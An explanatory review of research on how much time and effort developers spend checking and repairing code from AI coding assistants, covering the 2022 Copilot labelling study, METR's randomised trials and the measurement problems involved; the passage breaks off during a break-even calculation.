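# How much effort developers spend checking and repairing code written by language models

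## What counts as checking and repairing generated code, and how is the effort measured?

A developer can type the start of a function, or describe a change in ordinary English, and a language model will produce code that often runs at the first attempt but is sometimes wrong. Someone then has to decide whether to keep the code and fix it where it falls short. Researchers have studied this work since 2022 through laboratory sessions, usage data from code editors, field trials and surveys. The value of the tools depends largely on how much effort this work takes, because reading the code can use up time saved on typing. A developer who skips the reading may pass a fault on to the program's users.

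*Beyond Productivity* (2026), a study of developers' mental load, lists the tasks involved in working with a code-generating tool: choosing how to interact with it, writing the request, understanding the generated code, judging whether that code is correct, and fitting it into the existing project.

### Three ways of working

Studies of generated code cover autocomplete, chat and coding agents, and these leave the developer with very different things to check.

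An autocomplete assistant predicts the next lines from the code around the cursor and shows them in grey. The developer presses a key to accept the suggestion or rejects it by continuing to type. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in June 2021, made this format popular. The developer checks a line, or at most a function, in a file they already have open and in mind.

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT (November 2022) answer a written request with a block of code and an explanation. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes how developers using the early versions moved the code into their own projects by hand. They had to check that the code did what they asked and that it suited a project the model had never seen, with its own names, library versions and data formats. Chat has since moved into the editor. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579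 such sessions, found developers asking the assistant itself to review code or inspect the running program. A developer who does this is judging a report on the code from the same system that wrote the code.

A coding agent reads a project, edits files and runs commands over many steps to complete a task. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, liken using autocomplete and chat to pair programming, and using an agent to working with a fellow engineer. The developer typically receives a diff, which shows the lines added and removed and may span many files. It often arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the shared code. The amount of code can surprise developers. One participant in the 2025 study complained to the agent that it had created ten files of more than 1,000 lines each. Agents also ask permission to run commands,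 so developers must judge actions as well as code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, treats reviewing code and approving actions separately, because developers who review code carefully often approve actions with little scrutiny.

### Validation, repair and reliance

Validation, or checking, is everything a developer does to decide whether generated code is acceptable, from glancing at it to running a full test suite. Repair means changing code that is wrong or unsuitable by editing it, prompting again, or deleting and rewriting it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the same two terms in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, for which they gave 28 participants Java programs containing known bugs that Copilot had produced. The two activities overlap in practice. Someone who steps through a program to find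 out why a total is wrong is both checking the code and beginning to repair it, and time recorded as "debugging" includes both.

Checks differ in how much they can reveal. Suppose a model writes a function that returns the number of days in a month. The developer sees familiar keywords, compiles the code and runs it without an error. Here, "shallow validation" means checking surface signs like these, and "semantic validation" means comparing what the code does with what it is meant to do, by careful reading, reasoning or well-chosen tests. A good test for this function would be February 1900, which had 28 days although 1900 is divisible by four. These are working labels for the ends of a scale, not established categories. Running the code is shallow validation if the developer only watches for a crash, but semantic validation if she knows the right answer beforehand. A glance may be enough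 for a line that she was about to type anyway, so a shallow check isn't necessarily careless.

The scientists surveyed in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) covered much of this scale. Some ran the code to see whether it produced an error, and a few independently reworked the result. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025) makes a similar distinction for automated pipelines, where no person reads the code. Model-written programs for small devices compiled even though their sensor logic was missing or consisted of placeholders, and the paper calls for "semantic" validation in addition to compilation and simple input-output checks.

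The provenance of code, meaning whether a person or a model wrote it, is not always obvious. Tang and colleagues told half of their participants that Copilot had written the programs. Eleven of the 14 participants they did not tell said afterwards that they had not realised this.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong output because it came from the tool, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. To measure either, a researcher has to know which output was wrong. Measuring over-reliance also requires a comparison with how developers check human-written code, since a developer who misses a bug in generated code might have missed the same bug in a colleague's code. The acceptance rate, which is the share of generated pieces that the developer accepts, isn't enough to measure either, because a high rate could result from good code or poor checking.

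### The instruments and their blind spots

Checking happens mostly in the head, and every instrument catches only some trace of it.

**Editor logs** record keystrokes, pasted blocks and accepted suggestions with exact times. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, used about 152 million events from 800 developers over two years. But logs don't show why a developer deleted a line, which may have been to repair generated code or to revise their own, and they don't record the reading and thinking between events. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, found that developers sometimes accept a suggestion just to see it with syntax highlighting, or to see where the next suggestion leads, and check it afterwards. With such deferred verification, the time from display to acceptance misses some of the checking, and the acceptance rate overstates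 approval.

**Sessions labelled by activity** provide information that other measures miss. Mozannar and colleagues had programmers watch a recording of their own session minutes after it ended and assign each stretch to one of twelve activities. Programmers know best what they were thinking, but they could misremember, two people may use the same label differently, and a stretch that mixed reading with typing got only one label.

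Categories are more uniform when researchers label screen recordings themselves, but the labels lack the developer's own knowledge of what she was doing. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) sorted the sessions of ten developers working with an agent into fourteen activities. They warn that recordings capture interaction but not thinking, because people read without touching the mouse or leave a window open while looking elsewhere.

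**Randomised trials** can estimate how long the same work would have taken without the tool, which logs and recordings cannot. In the best-known one, from the evaluation organisation METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly chose whether developers could use AI on each of 246 real tasks, and compared the completion times that developers reported. This comparison gives only total time, so the researchers also had to label screen recordings to learn how developers spent it.

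A clock also misses whatever the developer failed to catch. The independent researcher Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft with two wrong figures in it. One checks it, fixes both figures and finishes in 34 minutes; the other likes the draft and finishes in six. By the stopwatch, the analyst who checked nothing has saved more. Lijo proposes reporting a pair of numbers instead, both taken from finished work:

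- time saved, τ = 1 − (mean time with the tool ÷ mean time without it)
- excess escaped defects, δ = (share of finished work with a defect, with the tool) − (the same share without it)

When δ is positive, dividing the mean minutes saved per task by δ gives the repair time per defect at which the tool stops saving time overall. In Lijo's example, the tool saves 18 minutes a task and δ is 0.03, or three more defects in every hundred tasks, so the tool loses time overall if a defect takes more than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to fix later. This calculation requires an independent audit of the finished work, which is expensive.

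**Eye tracking** measures reading most directly. Tang and colleagues recorded gaze 60 times a second and matched each point to the piece of code under it, which let them distinguish reading code from reading the comments beside it. They counted a gaze that stayed in one place for more than 200 milliseconds as a fixation, a common sign of attention, but a long fixation may mean either careful reasoning or confusion. The method also requires a laboratory. In this study, participants worked in one room with constant light and were told not to move their heads much.

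**NASA-TLX** is the standard questionnaire for cognitive load, the demand a task places on attention and working memory. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their performance, effort and frustration. Researchers need such a measure because time spent is a poor substitute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that someone may spend less time on a task but more mental effort reviewing AI output. The questionnaire's weakness is that it measures perceived effort. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) measured load during the work with response tasks and a wearable sensor, and concluded that developers do not accurately perceive how much effort managing AI tools takes.

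**Surveys and interviews** cover working conditions that a laboratory cannot reproduce, and they are the simplest way to find out why people check code as they do. However, they depend on memory and candour. Respondents forget routine checks, and few people like to admit that they approved code unread. Sergeyuk and colleagues compared a survey of 62 developers with logs of developers' activity. Half the respondents reported no change in how often they edited their code, but in the logs, the monthly count of deletions grew by about 102 each month among users of an AI assistant, against 7.6 among non-users. The contrast is only suggestive, because the survey drew on a separate panel and deletions may have been rising faster among keen adopters anyway.

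### What "share of time spent checking" can mean

Take an invented session. A developer spends an hour adding an export function to a program with the help of a chat assistant.

| Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Writing her own code | 15 |
| Writing prompts | 6 |
| Waiting for output | 4 |
| Reading generated code | 9 |
| Running tests | 12 |
| Editing generated code | 6 |
| Idle or answering messages | 8 |

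If checking means only reading the generated code, the developer spent 9 of 60 minutes on it, or 15%. Including the 12 minutes she spent running tests raises the share to 35%, although some of that time went to testing code she wrote herself. Adding her edits, which are repair, brings it to 45%. The denominator matters as much as the definition. Reading and testing took 35% of the full hour, but 57% of the 37 minutes she spent on the assistant and its output.

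The share of time spent checking can also rise when the checking time stays the same. Suppose a better tool writes the code that took her 15 minutes to write, and she reads and tests for as long as before. The session falls to 45 minutes, and the share spent reading and testing rises from 35% to 47%. Comparing percentages across tools therefore requires the minutes as well.

Published figures vary with the activities they count. In the Copilot sessions that Mozannar and colleagues labelled, programmers spent 22.4% of their time verifying suggestions, 34.3% verifying or editing them, and 51.5% on all activities related to Copilot. None of these figures includes testing, but Tang and colleagues cite the same study for a figure of 37.99% that does. Becker and colleagues also label "reviewing AI outputs" separately from testing and debugging.

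When developers use an agent, the measured effort depends on whether the agent's running time counts. Among participants who solved their task correctly, Chen and colleagues measured an average of 25.1 minutes of effort with Copilot and 12.5 with an agent. The agent figure covers only the time when the agent was idle and the person was reading its output or writing the next instruction. Including the agent's running time raises it to 27.9 minutes. Whether the agent halved the effort or slightly lengthened the job depends on what the developer could do while it ran. Neither figure isolates the time spent checking. Qiao and colleagues advise researchers to report each checking activity separately and never to add them into one total.

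### Why the date of the tool matters

A tool can change a great deal while keeping the same product name. Mozannar and colleagues studied the August 2022 version of Copilot, which offered grey suggestions at the cursor. In Qiao and colleagues' sessions of March 2026, Copilot worked as an agent, running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and could edit files and execute commands. Checking time measured with one of these versions is therefore a poor guide to checking time with the other.

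The quality of generated code has also changed. According to *Agentic Delegation*, the best model in 2023 resolved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test that uses real problems from open-source projects, so the first agents were of little use. A tool's error rate affects how much checking is worthwhile. In Lijo's mathematical model of a worker who knows the error rate, each tenfold fall in that rate removes the same number of minutes of checking, about 2.3 times the average time it takes to find a fault, until errors are so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile. Developers seldom know the error rate, so they may keep checking a good tool as much as they checked a bad one, or stop checking too early.

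Most results from before 2025 describe autocomplete and chat, and their minutes and percentages are out of date. Findings about developers themselves may stay valid longer. Sergeyuk and colleagues argue that developers misjudge their own working habits because self-assessment is hard whatever the tool, and that more generated code will always need more sorting and editing. Their logs end in autumn 2024, before agents came into wide use, so they could not test either claim on agents.

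## How much of a coding session goes into checking autocomplete suggestions?

Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers using the August 2022 version of Copilot spent 22.4% of their session time checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, including writing new code. This is still the most detailed measurement available. Later studies of autocomplete have mostly measured related quantities, such as how long a suggestion stays on screen or how much of it remains in the code. Other papers still quote the 2022 figures, sometimes incorrectly.

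### The 2022 sessions

The researchers recruited 21 programmers through mailing lists inside one large organisation (three of the four authors worked at Microsoft Research). The participants ranged from graduate interns to senior engineers, and 15 of them had at least three years of professional experience. Eleven had never used Copilot and got a short spoken tutorial.

Each participant worked on one task over a video call. The researchers picked the task at random from eight, and picked again if the participant was unfamiliar with the subject. The tasks included solving a number puzzle, cleaning a dataset, and adding methods to an existing class. The instructions came as images so that participants couldn't paste them in as a prompt. The researchers designed the tasks to fit into 20 minutes, and participants took 12.2 minutes on average.

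Copilot's log divided each session into segments, and a new segment began whenever a suggestion appeared or the programmer accepted or rejected one. Participants later watched recordings of their sessions and gave the segments 3,137 activity labels, about 149 per person. The researchers excluded segments for which participants answered "I don't know", which made up 6.5% of session time. Participants gave that answer mostly where the video was unclear.

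The labels probably hide some checking, because a segment that mixed reading with typing counted as typing.

The table gives the average share of session time for all twelve activities. Its last three columns show which activities add up to the 34.3% for checking and editing suggestions, the 51.5% for everything related to Copilot, and the 37.99% that includes testing.

| Activity | Share of time | In the 34.3% | In the 51.5% | In the 37.99% |
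|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking about or verifying a suggestion | 22.40% | yes | yes | yes |
| Writing new functionality | 14.05% | | | |
| Editing the last suggestion | 11.90% | yes | yes | |
| Writing prompts | 11.56% | | yes | |
| Debugging or testing | 11.31% | | | yes |
| Thinking about new code to write | 10.91% | | | |
| Looking up documentation | 7.45% | | | |
| Editing code the programmer wrote | 4.28% | | | yes |
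| Waiting for a suggestion | 4.20% | | yes | |
| Accepting a suggestion to check later | 1.39% | | yes | |
| Writing documentation | 0.53% | | | |
| Not thinking about the task | 0.01% | | | |

Tang and colleagues describe the 37.99% as time spent verifying suggestions, debugging or testing, and "editing written code". In the original labels, "written code" means code that the programmers wrote themselves, so the total includes repairs to human code and leaves out the 11.90% spent editing suggestions. Adding the time spent verifying suggestions (22.40%), debugging or testing (11.31%) and editing suggestions (11.90%) gives about 45.6%. That is a little too high as a measure of time spent checking and repairing suggestions, because some of the testing was of the programmers' own code.

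The reported figures have since changed further. *Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification* (2025) reports that developers spend "up to 38%" of their time on verifying and repairing, which appears to be the same total, rounded and changed from an average to a maximum. *"My productivity is boosted, but ..."* (2025) reports that developers may spend over half their coding time verifying suggestions. If that figure comes from the 51.5%, it is a misreading, because verification made up less than half of the 51.5%.

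### How much people and tasks differed

Participants spent an average of 22.4% of the session checking suggestions, but the share varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Checking was the largest activity for only six of the 21, although all but one spent at least a tenth of the session on it. All Copilot-related activities together took more than 21% of every participant's session, and more than 47% for half of them.

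Some of this variation may come from the task. In their supplement, Mozannar and colleagues list the three activities that took the most time in each task. Participants who wrote simple classes, routine code that Copilot handled well, spent 30.3% of their time checking suggestions and 26.0% writing prompts. For those who cleaned and transformed a dataset, checking was not in the top three, so it took at most 16.4% of their time. They spent more time working out what to write and looking things up. But each task had between one and four participants, so one slow reader could change these figures substantially.

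### Deferred verification

The 2022 Copilot offered code one line at a time, which often encouraged programmers to accept code first and check it later. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a class for logistic regression, a standard statistical model, in which two suggested lines could not be judged properly when they appeared. One ended in an open bracket. A later one called a function named "cost" that did not exist yet, and that Copilot supplied only after the programmer had accepted the call.

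Suggestions that participants put off checking averaged 76 characters and the others 69, a difference well within chance. The researchers had guessed that people would put off checking long suggestions. Participants used the deferral label 61 times, in sessions where they accepted roughly 350 suggestions.

In one study, programmers later edited an accepted suggestion with probability 0.53 if they had deferred checking it, and 0.18 if they had checked it before accepting. The study can't distinguish between two explanations that fit these figures equally well. Deferring may let bad code in, or programmers may accept suggestions they already know are only half right because fixing them is quicker than typing the code from scratch.

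The labels also show how much checking time an editor log misses after deferral. Deferred suggestions were on screen for an average of 3.25 seconds before the programmer accepted them. In 53.2% of cases the programmer then went straight on to check the code just accepted, and this took 22.5 seconds on average. Spread over all deferred suggestions, that adds about 12 seconds:

3.25 + (0.532 × 22.5) ≈ 15.2 seconds

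The researchers' corrected mean checking time is 15.21 seconds, nearly five times what the log alone would give. A few long checks pull the mean up, and the median rose less steeply, from 1.99 to 6.48 seconds. But the correction counts only checking that followed immediately, so it leaves out the time if a programmer came back to the code five minutes later.

Programmers later rechecked 19% of the suggestions they had verified before accepting, which raised the mean checking time for such suggestions from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds.

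The correction doesn't change the 22.4% of session time spent on verification, because that label covered accepted suggestions as well as those still on screen. But it matters to anyone who estimates checking time from editor logs.

### Why the acceptance rate misleads

Participants in the 2022 study accepted 34.0% of suggestions, with individual rates ranging from 14.3% to 60.7%. The labels show why acceptance rate is a poor measure of suggestion quality.

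Acceptance depended heavily on what the programmer was doing when the suggestion appeared. People accepted 80% of the suggestions they were verifying, but only 7% of those that appeared while they were writing new code. Copilot interrupted them with 234 suggestions while they were composing a prompt, and they accepted 10.7%. Many of those rejections were probably due more to timing than to quality. People also accepted 98% of the suggestions they put off checking until later, which inflated the overall acceptance rate.

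The acceptance rate is also a poor guide to effort. Mozannar and colleagues report that developers accepted 55.4% of suggestions in the logistic regression task and 23.9% in the task of editing an existing class, yet spent almost the same share of their time checking suggestions, 30.3% and 30.2%. Only five people did these two tasks, but the example shows that a rejected suggestion can take as much reading as an accepted one.

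Developers can delete much of a suggestion after accepting it, and a log would still record it as accepted. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's assistant, one participant accepted a complete sentence describing a program, then deleted more than half of it, stopping mid-word.

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, counted such cases. They gave 55 students in a first-year programming course an autocomplete tool that ran on Google's Gemini 3 and offered single lines. Per student, the averages were:

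- 36.3 suggestions ignored
- 18.4 accepted and left alone, including a few that students typed out by hand
- 17.7 accepted and immediately edited
- 0.6 accepted and immediately deleted

The students accepted about 50% of suggestions, but the rate falls to about 25% if it counts only the accepted suggestions they left unchanged. A few heavy users dominate these averages, and some of the edits may have been trivial.

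Mozannar and colleagues recommended measuring instead how many accepted suggestions survive in the code after a set time, such as ten minutes. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) have since collected such data outside the laboratory, using a VS Code extension that saved the open file whenever the developer paused for a second. From these snapshots they traced 5,831 completions accepted by 1,141 developers. The developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes, and in 21% of cases the first edit removed the code. An acceptance rate would count all of these as successes. The 31% does not apply to accepted code in general, though, because the researchers selected files that seemed to contain later edits.

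Whether a suggestion stays in the code is a better measure of its usefulness than whether the developer accepted it. But it still doesn't show whether anyone checked the code, because a faulty line can stay in simply because nobody read it.

The acceptance rate has meanwhile barely changed, although the models behind autocomplete have improved a great deal. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports a rate of about 30% for the cloud-based autocomplete in JetBrains editors and compares it with 27.5% for Copilot in 2022. Developers may have become more demanding, the tools may now attempt harder code, or most rejections may never have had much to do with quality.

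### What the 2022 figures can't support

The study had no group working without Copilot, so the 22.4% figure does not measure how much time Copilot added overall. Programmers without an assistant also reread their code and search the web for examples, which they then have to check. Seventeen of the 21 participants agreed that Copilot had helped them finish faster, but that can't be tested with the study's data.

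The setting also limits how far the figures apply to other work. The researchers chose short, self-contained tasks, and nobody would have to maintain the resulting code. Nineteen of the 21 participants wrote Python, and all came from one organisation. It is hard to say whether these conditions raised or lowered the estimate. Participants new to Copilot may have read its suggestions with unusual care, but having nothing at stake may have made people careless. Developers on real projects spend much of the day on work that these tasks left out, which may be one reason why Becker and colleagues recorded only about 9% of time for reviewing AI output in their 2025 trial.

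The researchers also did not track the code after the session, so the figures exclude any later work caused by faults that participants left in the code.

### Later measurements

*The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues, 2025) compared work with and without Copilot, which the 2022 study did not do. Ten undergraduates added features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first without Copilot and then with it. With Copilot they finished 35% faster, and they spent 11% less time writing code by hand and 12% less time searching the web. So some of the time spent checking suggestions probably replaces other work instead of adding to it. Because every student worked without Copilot first, practice with the application may explain part of the gain. The Copilot of 2025 also included chat, so the study didn't test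 autocomplete alone.

In a larger study, *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted Mozannar's labelling software. They asked 76 participants, mostly students in software engineering courses, to work for up to 25 minutes and then label their own recordings. Sixty-two could use any AI assistant, and 14 worked without one. After adjusting for the task, the share of labelled intervals with the intention "to evaluate suggestions" was about 7 percentage points higher for AI users than for those without AI.

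That difference can't be turned into minutes, because participants chose the length of their own intervals and the analysis counted intervals regardless of length. Some difference was also bound to appear, since people without an assistant had few suggestions to evaluate. The researchers didn't assign the groups at random either; the 14 were people who rarely or never programmed with AI. Most of the AI users used ChatGPT and only 12 used Copilot, so the result is weak evidence about autocomplete.

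The closest thing to a newer timing of autocomplete is the dwell time that Hutchison and colleagues measured, which runs from the moment a suggestion appears to the student's next action of any kind. It averaged 12.2 seconds, and individual students' averages ranged from 1.7 to 39.1 seconds. The nearest equivalent in the 2022 data, the mean time from display to acceptance or rejection, was 6.1 seconds. The difference doesn't show that checking now takes twice as long, because the newer study measured first-year students and the 2022 data came mostly from experienced professionals. Dwell time also includes time students spent on other things while a suggestion was on screen, such as rereading the assignment, and excludes any checking they did after accepting it.

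The same experiment gives some idea of whether a long dwell means careful checking. The tool occasionally suggested a deliberately wrong line, such as one that lowered a counter when the program needed to raise it. Students with longer average dwell times accepted somewhat fewer of these lines, but the link was weak (a rank correlation of −0.26, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). The link was much stronger for students who more often pressed Tab and left the code alone, who accepted more of the wrong lines (a correlation of 0.73). Part of that correlation is automatic, since a student who accepts almost every suggestion will also accept most of the wrong ones.

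## How much time does checking take on real projects, and does it cancel the time saved?

In a randomised trial on real open-source projects in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, which is too little to explain the whole slowdown. Developers now have better tools and probably save time, but the saving has become harder to measure, partly because many of them refuse to work without AI.

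### The early-2025 trial

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that randomised trials before 2025 found that developers worked 21–56% faster with AI. The 56% comes from Peng and colleagues (2023), whose participants used Copilot to write a basic web server, a task that probably resembles much of the code in models' training data.

To test AI on ordinary work, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience contributing to their projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting code.

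Each developer listed real issues, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all issues, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor that includes autocomplete, chat and an agent, with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

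*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites three field experiments in which AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26% among 4,867 developers. But developers can complete more tasks simply by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. In the METR trial, the issues were listed in advance, so developers couldn't split them after learning whether they could use AI.

Developers reported the time they actively spent on each issue, including any changes they made after another contributor reviewed the code. The researchers then fitted this equation:

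log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time taken, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. The percentage change due to AI is e^β − 1. Including the forecast adjusts for the difficulty of the issues, which mattered because the AI issues happened to be slightly harder. A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, compared with 19% from the equation.

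The result doesn't seem to depend on how developers reported their time. For issues with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the developers' own reports. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

Inexperience with Cursor does not appear to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of participants had used it before, but they slowed down about as much as the others. The two developers with more than 50 hours of experience averaged roughly no change in speed with AI. The paper originally counted only one of them, who appeared to be about 25% faster, which seemed to suggest that developers would eventually speed up with practice. After the paper came out, the second developer, who had been slower with AI, told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours.

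### How much of the slowdown was checking?

The researchers kept 74 labelled screen recordings with reliable data, 44 of them from issues where AI was allowed. In those 44, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning AI output and 4% waiting for it. In about a sixth of these 44 recordings, the developer never prompted a model. If the 9% is an average over all 44, the share in recordings where the developer did prompt one was closer to 11%.

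Much of this effort went into code that developers didn't keep. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations, and after a rejection they either tried another prompt or gave up. One said he "wasted at least an hour" on an issue before undoing every change and writing the code himself.

Developers also had to work on the code they accepted. In the exit survey, 75% said they typically read every line of generated code they used. All the developers said they had to modify the generated code, and 56% said they usually made major changes, such as deleting pieces or restructuring it. These are self-reports from 16 people, but they are plausible because the developers were going to submit the code under their own names to projects with strict reviewers.

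The time spent reviewing, cleaning up and waiting for AI output seems to account for most of the slowdown. Suppose an issue takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Reviewing and cleaning up the output takes about 11 of those minutes, and waiting for it takes about 5. Without either, the developer would need about 103 minutes, roughly as long as working by hand. This estimate is rough because it applies percentages from 44 recordings to the whole trial.

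One possible reason is that the tools saved little time. Becker and colleagues found that developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew well, where they could already work quickly. The models also lacked information that the developers had never written down. For example, one developer said that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, which a model had no information about.

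Another possibility is that much of the checking was recorded under other labels. The labellers counted running tests, trying out the program and using a debugger as testing, whether a person or a model had written the code. If a developer read a generated function for one minute and then tested it for ten, only the one minute counted towards the 9%. The label therefore covers only part of validation, along with part of repair.

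The recordings may also have missed later checking. The labellers started with the shorter recordings, and many developers didn't record small changes that reviewers asked for. After review, developers spent an average of 15 more minutes on an issue when AI was allowed and 9 more when it wasn't, though this difference could be due to chance.

Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that the slowdown applies in other settings. They say their results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. One participant, who was using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time, estimated that he would have needed three more hours without AI.

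### Why 9% and 22.4% don't conflict

The 9% is much lower than the 22.4% of session time that programmers spent checking Copilot's suggestions in 2022. The 9% also includes cleaning up generated code, so the closest 2022 equivalent is the 34.3% that includes editing suggestions. Different definitions therefore don't explain the gap, since matching them more closely makes it wider.

The percentage is lower in the METR trial partly because its tasks were longer and involved more than coding. The 2022 sessions were short coding exercises, while an issue in the METR trial took two hours on average, and the developer also had to read the issue, find the right place in a large codebase, run the project's tests and prepare a pull request. Measured in minutes, however, checking took longer in the METR trial. The recordings that the researchers kept averaged 68 minutes, so 9% is about 6 minutes, while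 22.4% of a 12.2-minute session in 2022 is less than 3.

The tools and labelling methods also differed. Copilot in 2022 showed suggestions continually, and the programmers themselves labelled the moments they spent considering one. Developers in the METR trial also used autocomplete on most issues where AI was allowed, but outside observers labelled their recordings. The observers were told to label a stretch as writing code if the developer was writing for more than half of it, so a two-second look at a suggestion would usually have been counted as writing code.

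The 22.4% describes how much autocomplete occupies someone who is writing code, and the 9% is the share of a whole task spent visibly reading and tidying AI output, so neither figure is a general rate of checking.

### Believed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers in the METR trial forecast that AI would cut their completion times by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut them by 20%, but it had increased them by 19%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% cut and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting a 38% cut.

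Developers don't do the same issue twice, so they can't directly compare working with AI to working without it. They may also mistake less effort for less time. Some participants said working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor.

The developers could roughly predict which issues AI would help with most, but they consistently overestimated how much time it would save. AI didn't slow them down on issues where they expected to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell. Becker and colleagues think this optimism contributed to the slowdown, because the developers were free to stop using AI on any issue and often didn't. Developers who believe AI is saving them time have little reason to stop using it, even when checking takes a long time.

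More recent surveys report larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, respondents gave lower median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, which may be because people use AI for quick jobs that matter less. The median respondent also recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, when the METR trial was recording a slowdown. Both results can be true, since the trial involved different people and measured speed rather than value, but they show why such recollections need caution.

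METR doubts the largest claims in its survey. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

Developers seem to notice that AI saves them less time on reviewing than on other work. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and in the second round 82% said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of six tasks on which the average answer did not indicate a saving. One participant complained that AI had increased the time spent asking "is this code correct".

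### The second METR trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten developers from the original trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and called them an unreliable signal of AI's current effect. The table gives METR's (2026) estimates for both trials, with a minus sign where AI shortened the work.

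| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts that misreported these numbers by claiming METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. The 18% applies only to the ten returning developers. The intervals for both groups range from a substantial saving to a 9% slowdown, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

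The more serious problem is that the trial missed some developers and tasks. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The trial therefore lacked many of the tasks on which AI might have saved the most time, and its estimates of the time saved are probably too low.

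Agents also made time harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and some found it difficult to say how long the original task had taken. Some also said the quality of their work was different with AI, for example with more or fewer tests, in which case the times with and without AI don't measure the same job.

METR considers it likely that AI was speeding up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. A short summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says, less cautiously, that the data suggest "material acceleration". The first trial is a reason to prefer the cautious version. Developers' refusal to work without AI shows they expect it to save them a lot of time, but participants in the first trial, in early 2025, expected that too.

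A blogger who writes as TFD reanalysed the published data to see how much the missing tasks might matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% time saving over the whole sample, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the best cases in the data, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD chose values that favoured a large saving and doesn't present the result as a best guess. If AI made the missing tasks ten times faster, though, 20% would be too low.

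The update also doesn't break down working time by activity, so it can't show whether the share spent reviewing rose or fell from 9%.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for training a model. The researchers randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This suggests that results from tools even a few months old can be out of date. But the pilot compared two models on one task, so it does not estimate the time saved over working by hand.

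### The break-even point

An assistant saves a developer time on a piece of code only if prompting, waiting, checking and repair together take less time than writing the code by hand. The total has to include the attempts that the developer rejects. If the developer keeps trying until an attempt is acceptable, the condition is:

(P + W + C) ÷ a + R < H

P, W and C are the average minutes spent prompting, waiting and checking per generation, and a is the acceptance rate. R is the average repair time per generation kept, counting those that need no repair as zero. H is the time it would take to write the code by hand, including testing.

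Developers in the early-2025 trial accepted just under 44% of generations, so those who checked every generation checked about 2.3 (1 ÷ 0.44) for each one they kept.

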